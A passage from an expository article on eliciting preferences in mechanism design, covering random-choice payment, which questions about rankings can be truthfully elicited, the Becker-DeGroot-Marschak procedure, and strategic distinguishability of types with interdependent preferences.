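| yxz | y | x |
| zxy | x | z |
| yzx or zyx | y | z |

A false report replaces at least one of the agent's picks with something she likes less and improves none of them.

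For the other half, take any payment rule with strict incentives and fix one result of the device. The alternatives an agent could get under that result by making different reports form a menu, and an honest agent must receive her favourite from it. Each result gives one such menu. Rankings of the same type receive the same payments, so they make the same picks from every menu. Rankings that make the same picks from every menu also receive the same payments, and they must belong to one type because strict incentives don't allow two types to have identical payments.

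### Why the planner pays for only one choice

Experimenters face the same problem when they ask subjects to make several choices, because paying for all of them can distort each one. Ohio State University gives the example of someone who dislikes risk but picks a risky stock over a safe treasury bill every time, because a portfolio of many stocks may carry little risk. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that she likes risk. If only one choice counts and she does not know which, she cannot build a portfolio.

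*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) shows that paying for one randomly selected choice is essentially the only safe method if the experimenter assumes no more than that people prefer a payment that is better whichever choice is selected. Paying for every choice works under a further assumption that rules out certain complementarities between the prizes.

### Favourite, worst and second-best

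"Which is your favourite?" corresponds to the single menu {x, y, z}, so the planner can elicit it by giving the agent whatever she names. "Is x your favourite?" asks for less, yet no list of menus generates its two types. The type "no" contains yxz, yzx, zxy and zyx, and every menu with at least two alternatives splits these four:

- {x, y} separates zxy, which picks x, from the other three.
- {x, z} separates yxz, which picks x, from the other three.
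- {y, z} and {x, y, z} separate the rankings with y above z from those with z above y.

Suppose the planner asks an agent whether x is her favourite, then chooses x if she says "yes" and tosses a coin between y and z if she says "no". An agent with utilities of 10 for y, 9 for x and 0 for z has an expected utility of 5 if she truthfully says "no" and 9 if she lies.

Known probabilities do not help here. Expected utility is linear, so if a rule makes the payment for "no" strictly better both for this agent and for one with utilities of 10 for z, 9 for x and 0 for y, an agent with the average of their utilities, 9 for x and 5 each for y and z, also strictly prefers that payment. A tiny difference between y and z would make her ranking strict without changing this preference, and since x is her favourite, she would be lying when she said "no".

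With known probabilities, the planner can find out an agent's least favourite of three alternatives by asking her to name it and giving her each of the other two with probability ½. Suppose her ranking is zxy, with z best and y worst. If she truthfully names y, she gets z or x. Naming x would swap her chance of x for an equal chance of y, and naming z would swap her chance of z for an equal chance of y. Both are worse for her, whatever her attitude to risk.

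This rule works only if the probabilities are exactly equal and the agent believes they are. Let her utilities be 10 for z, 1 for x and 0 for y, and suppose she suspects that z comes up 45 per cent of the time if she names y and 55 per cent if she names x. Naming y, the honest answer, then gives her an expected utility of 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 1 = 5.05, while naming x gives her 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Implementing one randomly drawn choice avoids this problem, because a biased draw never makes a false choice attractive.

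Azrieli and colleagues generalise the averaging argument into a necessary condition, *convexity*, which requires a type to contain every ranking that agrees with all the comparisons its members share. The question "Which is your second choice?" violates convexity because yxz and zxy both put x second but agree on no comparison, so a convex type containing both would have to contain all six rankings.

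Convexity is not enough for every question. Suppose the planner wants to distinguish type A = {xyz}, type B = {yxz, yzx} and type C = {zyx, zxy, xzy}, all of which are convex.

1. The rankings xyz (type A) and yxz (type B) differ only in the order of x and y. Agents with these rankings might care about z far more than about anything else, so the payments for A and B must give z the same probability. To attract the agent who prefers x, the payment for A must then give x a higher probability than the payment for B.
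2. The rankings yzx (type B) and zyx (type C) differ only in the order of y and z, so by the same reasoning B and C must give x the same probability.
3. So must C and A, because xzy and xyz also differ only in the order of y and z.

The payment for A would have to give x a higher probability than itself, a contradiction of the same kind as in cyclic monotonicity.

Convexity is enough for questions that treat all alternatives alike. Such a question divides the positions in the ranking into consecutive blocks and asks which alternatives are in each block. With four alternatives there are eight such questions, counting the one with a single block, which asks nothing. If the planner cannot rely on known probabilities, only four of the eight remain, those that ask for the first few positions in order and nothing about the rest. The planner can therefore elicit an unordered top two with a fair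 coin that the agent trusts, but not without one.

### Why a coarser question can be harder

The planner can always elicit the complete ranking by drawing a random pair of alternatives and giving the agent the one that their reported ranking puts higher. The planner can also ask nothing. Between these extremes, only some questions can be made to elicit truthful answers, so merging types can turn a question that does into one that cannot.

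The planner can reward honesty only with the alternatives themselves. To stop someone with ranking yxz from claiming that x is her favourite, the rule has to reliably reward her for answering "no", which means giving her y. But it then has to give z to an agent who also answers "no" but whose favourite is z, and it can do that only if the two agents' reports differ.

A planner can always combine elicitable questions by asking both and paying for one at random, but cannot always elicit just the information they have in common. Suppose the options are x, y and z. The planner can elicit an agent's favourite, and can also elicit the agent's choices from {x, y} and {x, z}. The most detailed question that could be answered from either response alone is whether x is the favourite, and that question is not elicitable by itself.

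An experimenter testing whether a subject's ranking satisfies some axiom would ideally ask a yes-or-no question, but the only two-way questions she can elicit answers to are those that a single choice between two alternatives settles. For most axioms she therefore has to learn more than necessary, and there may be no single best way to do so. Suppose the planner wants to know whether the agent prefers y to z and, if she does not, whether x is her favourite. No payment rule elicits exactly this. The menus {x, y, z} and {y, z} together answer the question but also reveal whether an agent who prefers y to z has x as her favourite. The menus {x, z} and {y, z} answer it too, but also reveal how such an agent ranks x and z. Neither list is less intrusive than the other, because each reveals something the other does not.

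### A test on the map of rankings

Checking a partition against every possible list of menus quickly becomes impractical, since five alternatives allow 26 menus and over 67 million lists. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, replaces the search with a geometric test. The test represents each ranking as a point and draws a line between two points if their rankings differ only by swapping two neighbouring alternatives. With three alternatives, this gives a hexagon. The *boundary* of a partition consists of the lines whose two ends belong to different types.

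| Side | Swap | "Favourite?" | "Is x your favourite?" | "Worst?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz–yxz | x, y at the top | Boundary | Boundary | – |
| zxy–zyx | x, y at the bottom | – | – | Boundary |
| xzy–zxy | x, z at the top | Boundary | Boundary | – |
| yxz–yzx | x, z at the bottom | – | – | Boundary |
| yzx–zyx | y, z at the top | Boundary | – | – |
| xyz–xzy | y, z at the bottom | – | – | Boundary |

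For a list of menus to generate the partition, the boundary must satisfy two conditions.

- If it includes a swap at the bottom, it must include the swap of the same pair at the top. Only the menu {y, z} separates xyz from xzy, and it also separates yzx from zyx. "Worst?" fails here.
- If it includes a swap at the top but not the swap of the same pair at the bottom, it must include all three swaps at the top. Only the menu {x, y, z} can produce that pattern, and it detects every change of favourite. "Is x your favourite?" fails here, because its boundary omits the swap of y and z at the top.

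In addition, it must be possible to walk between any two rankings of the same type without leaving the type.

More alternatives produce a larger figure, the *permutohedron*, whose faces are squares and hexagons. A square comes from swapping two separate pairs, and each pair of opposite sides must be either both on the boundary or both off it. A hexagon comes from rearranging three neighbouring alternatives while the others stay put. The first condition applies to every hexagon.

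The second condition now links different hexagons. Suppose the boundary includes a top swap in a hexagon but not the matching bottom swap. Some menu must produce this pattern, and it must contain the three moving alternatives and nothing ranked above them, though it may contain some ranked below. Among the hexagons that show the pattern for the same three alternatives, take one where the set ranked below is as small as possible. The menu must then consist of the three alternatives and everything below them. Every suitable list includes this menu, so the boundary must also include every top swap in the other hexagons with the same three alternatives and the same set below them.

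Kumar proves that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The proof also shows that every suitable list must contain the menus that the hexagons force, plus each pair whose swap in the last two places is on the boundary, and that these menus are enough. They therefore form the unique smallest list, which Azrieli and colleagues had already shown to exist. For example, suppose a planner wants the complete ranking from everyone except those whose favourite is x, who need not rank y and z. The smallest list is {x, y}, {x, z} and {x, y, z}. It is the cheapest list under any cost rule in which adding a menu never lowers the cost.

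The problem is easier for a planner who does not mind learning more than the agent's type. Kumar reports that Paul Healy and a co-author showed in 2026 that a list of menus determines the agent's type if it detects every swap on the boundary, even if it also detects other swaps.

### Shortlists

Kumar applies the test to a firm that asks customers for an unranked shortlist of acceptable products. A product is acceptable if the customer prefers it to an outside option o, such as receiving nothing. The firm's policy specifies which products belong on the shortlist for each ranking, under four requirements:

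- the shortlist contains only acceptable products;
- if it contains a product, it also contains every product the customer likes better;
- it is empty only if no product is acceptable;
- the names of the products make no difference.

Many policies meet these requirements, such as "list your best two acceptable products". But without relying on known probabilities, the only two the firm can elicit exactly are the customer's favourite acceptable product and the complete set of acceptable products.

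The firm can use a simple rule to elicit either one acceptable product or the complete set. To elicit one, it gives the customer the product she names, or the outside option if she names none. To elicit the complete set, it draws a product at random and gives it to her if it is on her list, and otherwise gives her the outside option. Leaving out an acceptable product or including an unacceptable one can only hurt her. Neither rule reveals how she ranks the products on her list.

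A limit of two products per list fails even when there are only three, a, b and c. Customers with rankings abco and acbo should submit {a, b} and {a, c}. To tell them apart, the firm needs a menu that contains b and c but not a. That menu also separates bcao from cbao, though both customers should submit {b, c}, so the firm learns an order it should not learn from this list. The same problem rules out every limit between one and the total number of products.

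The result depends on the customer being free to distrust the device. If the device is a fair coin that she trusts, a limit of two products works. The firm tosses the coin to choose between the two products she lists, or between the product and the outside option if she lists only one. If she lists none, she gets the outside option. An honest list then gives her an even chance of each of her two best options, or the outside option for certain if she likes that best, and no other list gives her anything better.

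### When the goal depends only on rankings

Voting and school-choice procedures usually ask for rankings of definite outcomes, even when the procedure uses a lottery. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that determine an agent's choices among lotteries stay private. *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* (Carroll 2018) gives an example with one agent, four outcomes and three possible rankings in which asking only for rankings leaves the designer worse off, even though the designer's goal depends only on rankings.

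| Agent's ranking | Acceptable lotteries (each outcome has probability ½) |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | a or d |
| b, c, a, d | b or c |
| a, b, c, d | Either of the two |

The designer can succeed by letting the agent choose between the lotteries. With the first ranking she always prefers "a or d", and with the second she always prefers "b or c". With the third, her choice depends on her utilities. If her utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 6, 5 and 0, she picks "b or c" (5.5 against 5). If they are 10, 3, 2 and 0, she picks "a or d" (5 against 2.5).

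A mechanism that collects only the ranking must assign the same lottery to every agent with the third ranking, and some of those agents will then report a different ranking. The revelation principle still holds, because a direct mechanism that collects the agent's utilities works. A ranking does not determine how the agent would choose in the original mechanism, so it is too coarse to serve as her type.

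The problem arises because the designer has flexibility about the third ranking. Carroll shows that asking for rankings is enough if the goal prescribes exactly one lottery for each profile of rankings, or allows only definite outcomes.

He also proves a more general result about very robust mechanisms. Suppose there are at least two agents, and each knows her own ranking, but her preferences over lotteries may depend on what the others know. A voter might know that she prefers one candidate to another, but the strength of that preference might depend on other voters' information. Honesty must be optimal for every combination of types as long as the others are honest. If the designer can achieve a goal for every way that preferences over lotteries could depend on others' information, a mechanism that asks only for rankings can achieve it. The theorem assumes that no agent is indifferent between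 two outcomes and that the set of acceptable lotteries includes its limit points.

Intuitively, letting one agent choose between lotteries no longer works well, because if her choice depends on what the others know, they will misreport their information to influence it.

The proof turns this into a comparison of lotteries. Write u·L for the expected utility of lottery L under utilities u. Suppose agent 2 changes from one type to another with the same ranking, that the change adds a small vector w to her utilities, and that the lottery changes from L to L′. Neither type gains by imitating the other if

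u₂·L ≥ u₂·L′ and (u₂ + w)·L′ ≥ (u₂ + w)·L,

and adding these inequalities gives w·(L′ − L) ≥ 0. The lottery can therefore move only in directions that w favours. Next, agent 1 changes type in a way that also adds w to his utilities, with the same effect. Because both agents' utilities depend on both types, Carroll can arrange for them to end up with entirely different utilities that represent the same rankings, although each change was small when it happened.

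With three outcomes, Carroll connects the same starting and finishing types by three such paths, using the directions (δ, −δ, 0), (0, δ, −δ) and (−δ, 0, δ). The directions sum to zero, so the three resulting inequalities sum to 0 ≥ 0 and must all be equalities, which is possible only if the starting and finishing lotteries are identical. The starting types can be agents who care almost only about getting their favourite outcome, and the finishing types agents who care almost only about avoiding their worst. Both kinds get the same lottery and neither may gain by lying, so no lie may raise the chance of the favourite or the chance of getting one of the top two. Agents report their rankings honestly whatever their utilities exactly when these two conditions hold.

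The dependence between agents can be arbitrarily small, which makes that assumption easier to accept. Ruling out indifference is more restrictive, because a student in a school match is indifferent among all assignments that send her to the same school. Indifferent agents have no reason to interfere with someone else's choice between lotteries, and Carroll gives an example where the theorem fails for this reason. He recovers the result by also requiring the mechanism to work for agents who do not maximise expected utility. A designer with good information about agents' utilities, or who needs the mechanism to work only for plausible ones, may still gain by asking for more than rankings.

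### Mechanisms that respond smoothly

A second argument for asking only for rankings relies on continuity. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) studies mechanisms that take each agent's reported utility for each alternative and return a lottery. It first shows that truthful mechanisms almost always ignore the scale and starting point of the utilities. Reporting 2u + 5 instead of u can change the lottery only for a negligible set of utilities, and continuity removes these exceptions.

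This rules out some appealing voting rules, such as choosing each alternative with probability proportional to its total utility. Multiplying one voter's utilities by ten would change these probabilities without changing any choice she would make, so the rule cannot be truthful.

A truthful mechanism can still respond to how strongly an agent prefers one alternative to another. Let her rank a above b above c, with utilities of 1 for a, θ for b and 0 for c, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The mechanism chooses a with probability ½ − θ²/4, b with probability θ/2, and c otherwise. An agent who reports θ′ expects

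½ − θ′²/4 + θθ′/2,

which falls short of what honesty would give her by (θ − θ′)²/4. An agent with θ = 0.2 gets a, b and c with probabilities 0.49, 0.10 and 0.41, and one with θ = 0.8 gets them with probabilities 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26.

Ehlers and colleagues rule out such mechanisms by requiring *uniform* continuity, under which any two sufficiently close lists of utilities lead to similar lotteries, however small the utilities are. Multiplying both agents' utilities by 0.001 gives the lists (0.001, 0.0002, 0) and (0.001, 0.0008, 0), which are almost identical, but the lotteries are as different as before because the scale cannot matter. A uniformly continuous mechanism therefore has to give both agents the same lottery, so it can depend only on rankings.

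The argument depends on the claim that these two agents are nearly alike. If utilities only represent choices among lotteries, their scale is arbitrary, and the rescaling doesn't change how differently the two agents choose. If every agent's best alternative has utility 1 and her worst has utility 0, the mechanism in the example is uniformly continuous. Ehlers and colleagues reply that utilities sometimes have natural units, such as the travel time to a public facility. Having little at stake is then a real feature of the agent, and a mechanism that responds strongly to a tiny difference looks defective. Carroll considers uniform continuity a strong requirement and points out that a mechanism satisfying it across all of an agent's utilities, not just those that rank the alternatives the same way, would have to ignore her report.

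### Asking for a price

Experimenters often want one piece of cardinal information, an agent's *certainty equivalent* for a lottery, the sum of money she considers exactly as good as the lottery. The standard method comes from *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964), which starts from the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility. The agent owns the lottery and states a price m for it. The experimenter then draws a random offer d. If d is at least m, the agent sells the lottery for d, and otherwise she keeps it.

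The procedure resembles a second-price auction because the price she states determines whether she sells the lottery but not how much she gets. It is also a case of paying for one randomly drawn choice, where each possible offer of d dollars defines a menu containing the lottery and d dollars. If her certainty equivalent is $40 and she states $50, she keeps the lottery when the offer is $45, though she would rather have the money.

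Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, prove that this kind of experiment elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the agent's preferences have an expected-utility representation. This is because the random offer turns the whole procedure into one large lottery, and agents who do not maximise expected utility may value the parts differently when combined.

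Consider an agent who is pessimistic about probabilities. She values a prospect by squaring the probability of getting at least the first dollar, the second dollar, and so on, and adding up the results. A half chance of $100 gives her each of the hundred dollars with probability ½, so she values it at 100 × ¼ = $25, and that is her certainty equivalent. Now suppose the offer is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. Measuring money in units of $100, stating a price m gives her a prospect worth

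V(m) = m(1 − m/2)² + ∫ₘ¹ (1 − x + m/2)² dx.

The slope of V is ½ − 3m/2 + m²/2, which is zero at m = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

| Stated price | Value of the whole procedure to her |
|---|---|
| $25.00 (her certainty equivalent) | $41.41 |
| $38.20 | $42.42 |
| $50.00 | $41.67 |

She therefore states $38.20 for a lottery that she would trade for any sum above $25. An agent who maximised expected money would state her certainty equivalent, $50.

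The same agent also produces a *preference reversal*, a well-known pattern in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. She would choose a sure $30 over the lottery, but if she had to price both, she would state $30 for the sure $30 and $38.20 for the lottery. Her preferences are transitive, although economists had worried that such reversals showed intransitivity. Karni and Safra make the same point more generally, for theories in which the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Her preferences instead violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, under which mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change which of them is better.

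The example assumes that she merges the random offer and the lottery into a single prospect. If she instead considered each possible offer separately, she would state $25, because honesty gives her the option she prefers at every offer. Azrieli and colleagues' results on random payment apply to agents who respect such offer-by-offer comparisons, whether or not they maximise expected utility. How people treat the two stages is therefore an empirical question. Safra, Segal and Spivak (1990), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism and Nonexpected Utility*, derived testable hypotheses from the account in which agents see a two-stage lottery and violate independence. Uzi Segal had also proposed a different explanation, that people fail to reduce two-stage lotteries to single ones. Keller, Segal and Wang (1993), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories*, tested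 the two explanations experimentally and found that Segal's fitted the data better.

How the choices are presented can also matter. *Separated Decisions* reports that paying for one random choice from a list became incentive compatible when the experimenters shuffled the rows and showed each on its own screen. Subjects then gave more answers that looked inconsistent, such as switching back and forth between the two options as the terms improved. Since subjects had no incentive to misreport, the paper attributes these answers to their preferences.

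## Types whose preferences depend on other agents

A planner can learn how one agent ranks the alternatives by offering her a list of menus, because her choices all follow from a single ranking. But suppose two dealers each examine a painting before bidding for it. Each dealer's opinion is evidence about the painting's quality, so how much dealer 1 wants it depends on what dealer 2 has noticed. Such agents have *interdependent preferences*. In a common model, a number θᵢ represents each agent i's information, and agent i's value for the object is θᵢ plus γ times the sum of the others' numbers. When γ is below 1, an agent's own information affects her value more than any other agent's does.

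The proof of the revelation principle still works for these agents when we replace uᵢ(x; θᵢ) with uᵢ(x; θ), which depends on everyone's type. Describing a type by its choices becomes harder. Dealer 1 may have a different ranking for each thing dealer 2 might have noticed, and her response to an offer made to her alone reveals only an average of these rankings. Hammond's intrinsic type, which lists the offers she would accept if the seller dealt only with her, therefore leaves out part of what determines her behavior.

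A designer can recover some of this information by having the agents play games. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017), in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, determine exactly which differences between types a game can reveal.

### An object worth 0 or 90

Bergemann and colleagues developed the result using an example. An object is worth the same to two agents, either 0 or 90 with equal probability. Neither the agents nor the seller can observe the value. Each agent privately sees a signal, low or high, that is right two times in three. The signals are independent given the object's true value.

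An agent with a high signal believes that the object is worth 90 with probability ⅔, so she will pay up to 60 for it. An agent with a low signal will pay up to 30. A seller who deals with only one agent can learn nothing else about her.

Now suppose the seller offers agent 1 a *claim* that delivers the object only if agent 2's signal is low, and another that delivers it only if that signal is high. She pays in advance and gets no refund if the claim is void. To work out what each claim is worth to her, she needs the probability of each signal and the value of the object in each case. If her own signal is high, agent 2's is also high with probability ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/9. If both signals are high, the object is worth 90 with probability (4/9)/(5/9) = ⅘, and if they conflict, they cancel out.

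| Agent 1's signal | Agent 2's signal | Probability, given agent 1's signal | Expected value of the object | Price agent 1 will pay for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 4/9 | 45 | 20 |
| High | High | 5/9 | 72 | 40 |
| Low | Low | 5/9 | 18 | 10 |
| Low | High | 4/9 | 45 | 20 |

The two prices add up to what she would pay for the object outright, but how the total divides between them is new information. The seller can't learn this division from agent 1 alone, because agent 2's signal is private. He has to make the claim depend on something agent 2 does, such as stating a price for the object. What agent 1 gets then depends on agent 2's choice, so the two are playing a game.

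### Games in place of menus

Two types are *strategically distinguishable* if some finite mechanism guarantees that they behave differently, meaning that it has no message both could send in equilibrium. They are indistinguishable if every finite mechanism has such a message. Mechanisms correspond to the menus a single agent faces, and a shared message corresponds to a shared choice.

The theorem describes a type by a *hierarchy of preferences*:

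- At level 1, the hierarchy records how the agent ranks lotteries over outcomes when the lottery does not depend on the other agents.
- At level 2, it records how she ranks plans in which the outcome may depend on the others' level-1 preferences.
- At level 3, the outcome may also depend on the others' level-2 preferences, and so on without end.

In the example, a high-signal agent's level-1 preference is a price of 60. At level 2, she will pay 20 for a claim that is valid if the other agent's price is 30, and 40 for one that is valid if it is 60. She will pay nothing for a claim tied to any other price. Higher levels add nothing here, because the other agent's price already reveals the signal.

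Bergemann and colleagues prove that two types are strategically distinguishable exactly when their hierarchies differ. The result holds for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, for *rationalizability*, and for every solution concept between the two that evaluates choices once agents know their own types. Rationalizability is a weaker prediction than equilibrium and excludes only actions that no belief about what other reasonable agents will do could justify.

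Compare the high-signal agent with an agent who is certain that the object is worth 60 to both agents and that everyone knows this. Both types will pay 60, so no offer to one agent alone can separate them. Suppose the seller asks agent 2 for a price, with an incentive to answer honestly, and offers agent 1 a claim to the object that is valid if agent 2 states 60. The claim is worth 60 to the certain agent and 40 to the high-signal agent, so at a price of 50 only the certain agent buys it.

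### Why the theorem holds

If two types have the same hierarchy, no mechanism can guarantee that they behave differently. To prove this for a given mechanism, we use an equilibrium in which each agent's message depends only on her hierarchy. The other agents' types then affect the outcome only through their hierarchies. An agent's own hierarchy determines how she ranks plans that depend on the others' hierarchies, so the two types rank their messages the same way and can send the same one. This proof works only if such an equilibrium exists, so the theorem for equilibrium covers only types from countable type spaces.

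For types whose hierarchies differ, the designer builds a mechanism in which agents report their hierarchies up to some level N. The designer randomly draws one agent, one level n and two plans, whose outcomes can depend on what the other agents reported at levels below n. The designer carries out whichever plan the agent's level-n report ranks higher. This extends the method of paying for one randomly drawn choice to choices whose results depend on other agents.

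At level 1, the plans don't depend on anyone else, so honesty is best whatever the others do. If the others' level-1 reports are honest, honesty is best at level 2, and the same reasoning applies at each later level. Two different hierarchies must differ at some finite level, so the two types send different reports when N is large enough. To keep the mechanism finite, the designer lets agents choose from a finite list of preferences at each level, and they report one close to their own.

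An agent's level-1 report also affects what the others get when the designer draws one of them and level 2. If agent 1 cares about that, she may gain by lying at level 1. The designer can discourage this by making each level much less likely than the one before. If level 1 is 99 times as likely as level 2, lying benefits her only if she gains more than 99 times as much at level 2 as she loses at level 1.

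The odds work only if the ratio of gain to loss has an upper limit. In a 2011 talk, Bergemann and colleagues obtained such a limit by assuming that each agent has an outcome that is worst for them whatever the others' types. The problem does not arise if agents care only about what they get themselves.

The theorem also assumes that everyone maximises expected utility and that everyone is certain of this. The reporting mechanism relies on expected utility because an agent who violates the independence axiom may misreport when plans are drawn at random, as the pessimistic seller did when pricing a lottery. The idea of a hierarchy does not depend on expected utility. Larry Epstein and Tan Wang's 1996 construction already allowed for agents who do not maximise it, and Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee (2016), in *Universal interactive preferences*, prove that a type space containing all the relevant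 hierarchies exists under more general conditions than Epstein and Wang assumed.

### Beliefs and values cannot be separated

The high-signal agent's prices for the two claims are products of a probability and a value. Other beliefs and values have the same products:

| | Other signal low | Other signal high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × value in the original description | 4/9 × 45 = 20 | 5/9 × 72 = 40 |
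| Probability × value in an alternative description | ½ × 40 = 20 | ½ × 80 = 40 |

In the alternative description, her signal gives her no information about the other agent's, but she values the object more if the other signal is high. Under both descriptions, she will pay 20 and 40 for the claims and 60 for the object. Her choices determine only the products of probability and value, so the seller cannot learn her beliefs and values separately.

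The two descriptions remain equivalent under every possible offer only if the value of money can also vary with the other agent's signal. Suppose the agent pays for the low-signal claim only if it turns out to be valid. In the original description she will pay up to $45. In the alternative she will also pay up to $45 if a dollar is worth 8/9 as much to her when the other signal is low, because 40 divided by 8/9 is 45. A dollar must also be worth 10/9 as much when the other signal is high. If a dollar always has the same value, a bet reveals her beliefs. A ticket that pays $90 if the other signal is low is worth $40 to an agent who gives a low signal a probability of 4/9, and $45 to one who gives it a probability of ½.

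Models with quasilinear preferences assume that a dollar is worth the same to an agent whatever the others know, so beliefs have a definite meaning in them. The alternative description makes the agents' types independent, but a designer still cannot apply the tests for truthful payments that assume independent types, because those tests also assume that money has this constant value.

Choices fix only the products, so they also can't show why one agent's preferences depend on another's. The 2011 talk gives an example with two detectives who can convict a suspect, acquit or reach no verdict. The suspect is equally likely to be innocent, to have committed the crime in the morning, or to have committed it in the afternoon. Each detective hears an alibi for either the morning or the afternoon. If the suspect is guilty, the alibis never cover the time of the crime. If the suspect is innocent,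 each alibi is independently equally likely to cover either time. Both detectives get 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

If the alibis differ, the suspect must be innocent. If they match, the suspect is guilty with probability ⅘. A detective thinks that her colleague's alibi matches hers with probability 5/6, so conviction and acquittal contribute these amounts to her expected payoff:

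| | Alibis match | Alibis differ |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 5/6 × ⅘ = ⅔ | 0 |
| Acquittal | 5/6 × ⅕ = 1/6 | 1/6 |

A second pair of detectives has no information about the crime. Each comes from one of two backgrounds and thinks her colleague is equally likely to share hers or not. Acquittal is always worth 1 to her. Conviction is worth 4 if her colleague has the same background and 0 otherwise, because she enjoys convicting people with a like-minded colleague. Her corresponding entries are 2 and 0 for conviction and ½ and ½ for acquittal, which are three times the numbers in the table. Both pairs therefore have the same preferences and behave alike in every mechanism, although the first pair care about each other's types for informational reasons and the second for psychological ones.

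The difference doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about the outcomes of agents' choices, but it does to someone who wants to judge whether the verdicts are just.

### Types that share a hierarchy

In the earlier example of an object worth 0 or 90, suppose that low-signal agents have a private use for the object that adds 30 to its value. It is now worth 18 + 30 = 48 to a low-signal agent if the other signal is low and 45 + 30 = 75 if the other signal is high. Her average value is 5/9 × 48 + 4/9 × 75 = 60, the same as a high-signal agent's.

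Both types therefore have the same level-1 preference. This means that a claim that depends on the other agent's level-1 preference is either always valid or always void, and both types will pay 60 for a claim that is always valid and nothing for one that is always void. By the same reasoning, their preferences agree at every level, so no mechanism can guarantee that they behave differently from each other, or from an agent who is certain that the object is worth 60 to everyone.

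They can still behave differently in some equilibria. Suppose each agent can opt out and get nothing, or opt in and pay 1. An agent who opts in while the other opts out also pays another 72 and gets the object. Consider strategies in which low-signal agents opt in and high-signal agents opt out. An agent who opts in against these strategies gets:

| Her signal | If the other signal is low (the other opts in) | If the other signal is high (the other opts out) | Expected gain |
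|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1, with probability 5/9 | 75 − 73 = 2, with probability 4/9 | ⅓ |
| High | −1, with probability 4/9 | 72 − 73 = −1, with probability 5/9 | −1 |

Since opting out yields 0, these strategies form an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, everyone opts out, because opting in would then mean paying 73 for an object worth 60 on average. Opting out is therefore an equilibrium action for both types, as the theorem requires, but only the low-signal type ever opts in. Bergemann and colleagues call two types *strategically equivalent* if they have the same set of equilibrium actions in every mechanism. This is a stricter requirement than indistinguishability, and these two types do not meet it.

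A designer who applies the revelation principle to this game must choose what the agents report. If they report their signals, the designer can opt in on behalf of those who report a low signal and opt out on behalf of the others, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. If they report their hierarchies of preferences, both types submit the same report, so the designer cannot reproduce the equilibrium. The hierarchy contains everything that games are guaranteed to reveal, but it can omit information that supports a particular equilibrium.

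A designer who wants full implementation, where every equilibrium produces the desired outcome, cannot use that extra information. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which strategies depend only on hierarchies, that equilibrium treats types with the same hierarchy alike. A rule that treats those types differently therefore cannot be the outcome of every equilibrium. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima found a condition of this kind in 1992 for fixed, finite type spaces, and Bergemann and colleagues generalise it.

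### Hierarchies of beliefs

The preference hierarchy is modeled on an older construction for beliefs. In Harsanyi's approach, each type has a belief about an unknown state of the world and the other players' types. We can translate that belief into a hierarchy, in which level 1 is the player's belief about the state, level 2 is her joint belief about the state and the others' level-1 beliefs, and so on. The levels have to be *coherent*. As *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) explains, a player's level-2 belief contains a belief about the state, which must match her level-1 belief.

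Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a *universal type space* in 1985. Under technical conditions, it contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs that any ordinary type space can generate. An economist who uses a small type space therefore selects part of the universal one and assumes the players are certain that the rest does not occur.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, ask whether the belief hierarchy contains everything that matters for behaviour. They study a game with two equally likely states, in which player 1 can take a safe 3/5 or choose a bet that pays 1 if player 2 plays L in one state or R in the other. Player 2 is indifferent between L and R.

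If each player has only one type, player 2's choice cannot vary with the state. The bet then pays off with probability ½, and player 1 takes the safe option. Now give player 2 two types, and let player 1's probabilities be:

| | Player 2 is of type A | Player 2 is of type B |
|---|---|---|
| State in which L wins | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| State in which R wins | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each state still has probability ½, and everyone is still certain that everyone thinks so, which leaves the belief hierarchies unchanged. But if type A plays L and type B plays R, the bet pays off with probability ⅔, so player 1 prefers it. Mertens and Zamir called such types redundant. Like the signals in the opt-in game, these types matter because they let players coordinate their actions with something the players cannot observe.

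Dekel and colleagues respond by changing the rule for predicting how people play. Under their rule, *interim correlated rationalizability*, a player may believe that the others' actions vary with the state in ways that their types do not explain. Player 1 can then justify the bet even when player 2 has only one type. Under this rule, types with the same belief hierarchy have the same set of possible actions in every game.

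When everyone is certain of everyone's utility function, preference hierarchies reduce to belief hierarchies, and Bergemann and colleagues' theorem includes the earlier results as a special case. Without that certainty, one preference hierarchy can correspond to several belief hierarchies. In the original example, one economist might write down the agents' beliefs about the true value, 0 or 90, and another their beliefs about the expected values 18, 45 and 72. The two belief hierarchies differ but represent the same choices.

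### How many levels a designer needs

A designer can elicit only finitely many levels, but behaviour can depend on levels far beyond them. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, illustrate this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game. Two players decide whether to invest in a project that is bad with probability α. A player who invests gains 1 if the project is good and the other player also invests, and otherwise loses 2. If the project is good, player 1 learns this and her computer sends player 2 a message. Every message that arrives triggers an automatic reply, and each message is lost with probability α.

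Let α = 0.1. Player 1 does not invest if she knows the project is bad. If player 2 has received nothing, then either the project is bad or the message got lost, and the probability that it is bad is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Investing would give him at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58, so he does not invest. If player 1 knows that the project is good but has received no reply, she assigns probability 0.53 to player 2 having received nothing, in which case he will not invest. She therefore does not invest either. The same argument applies to each further message, so neither player invests however many messages arrive.

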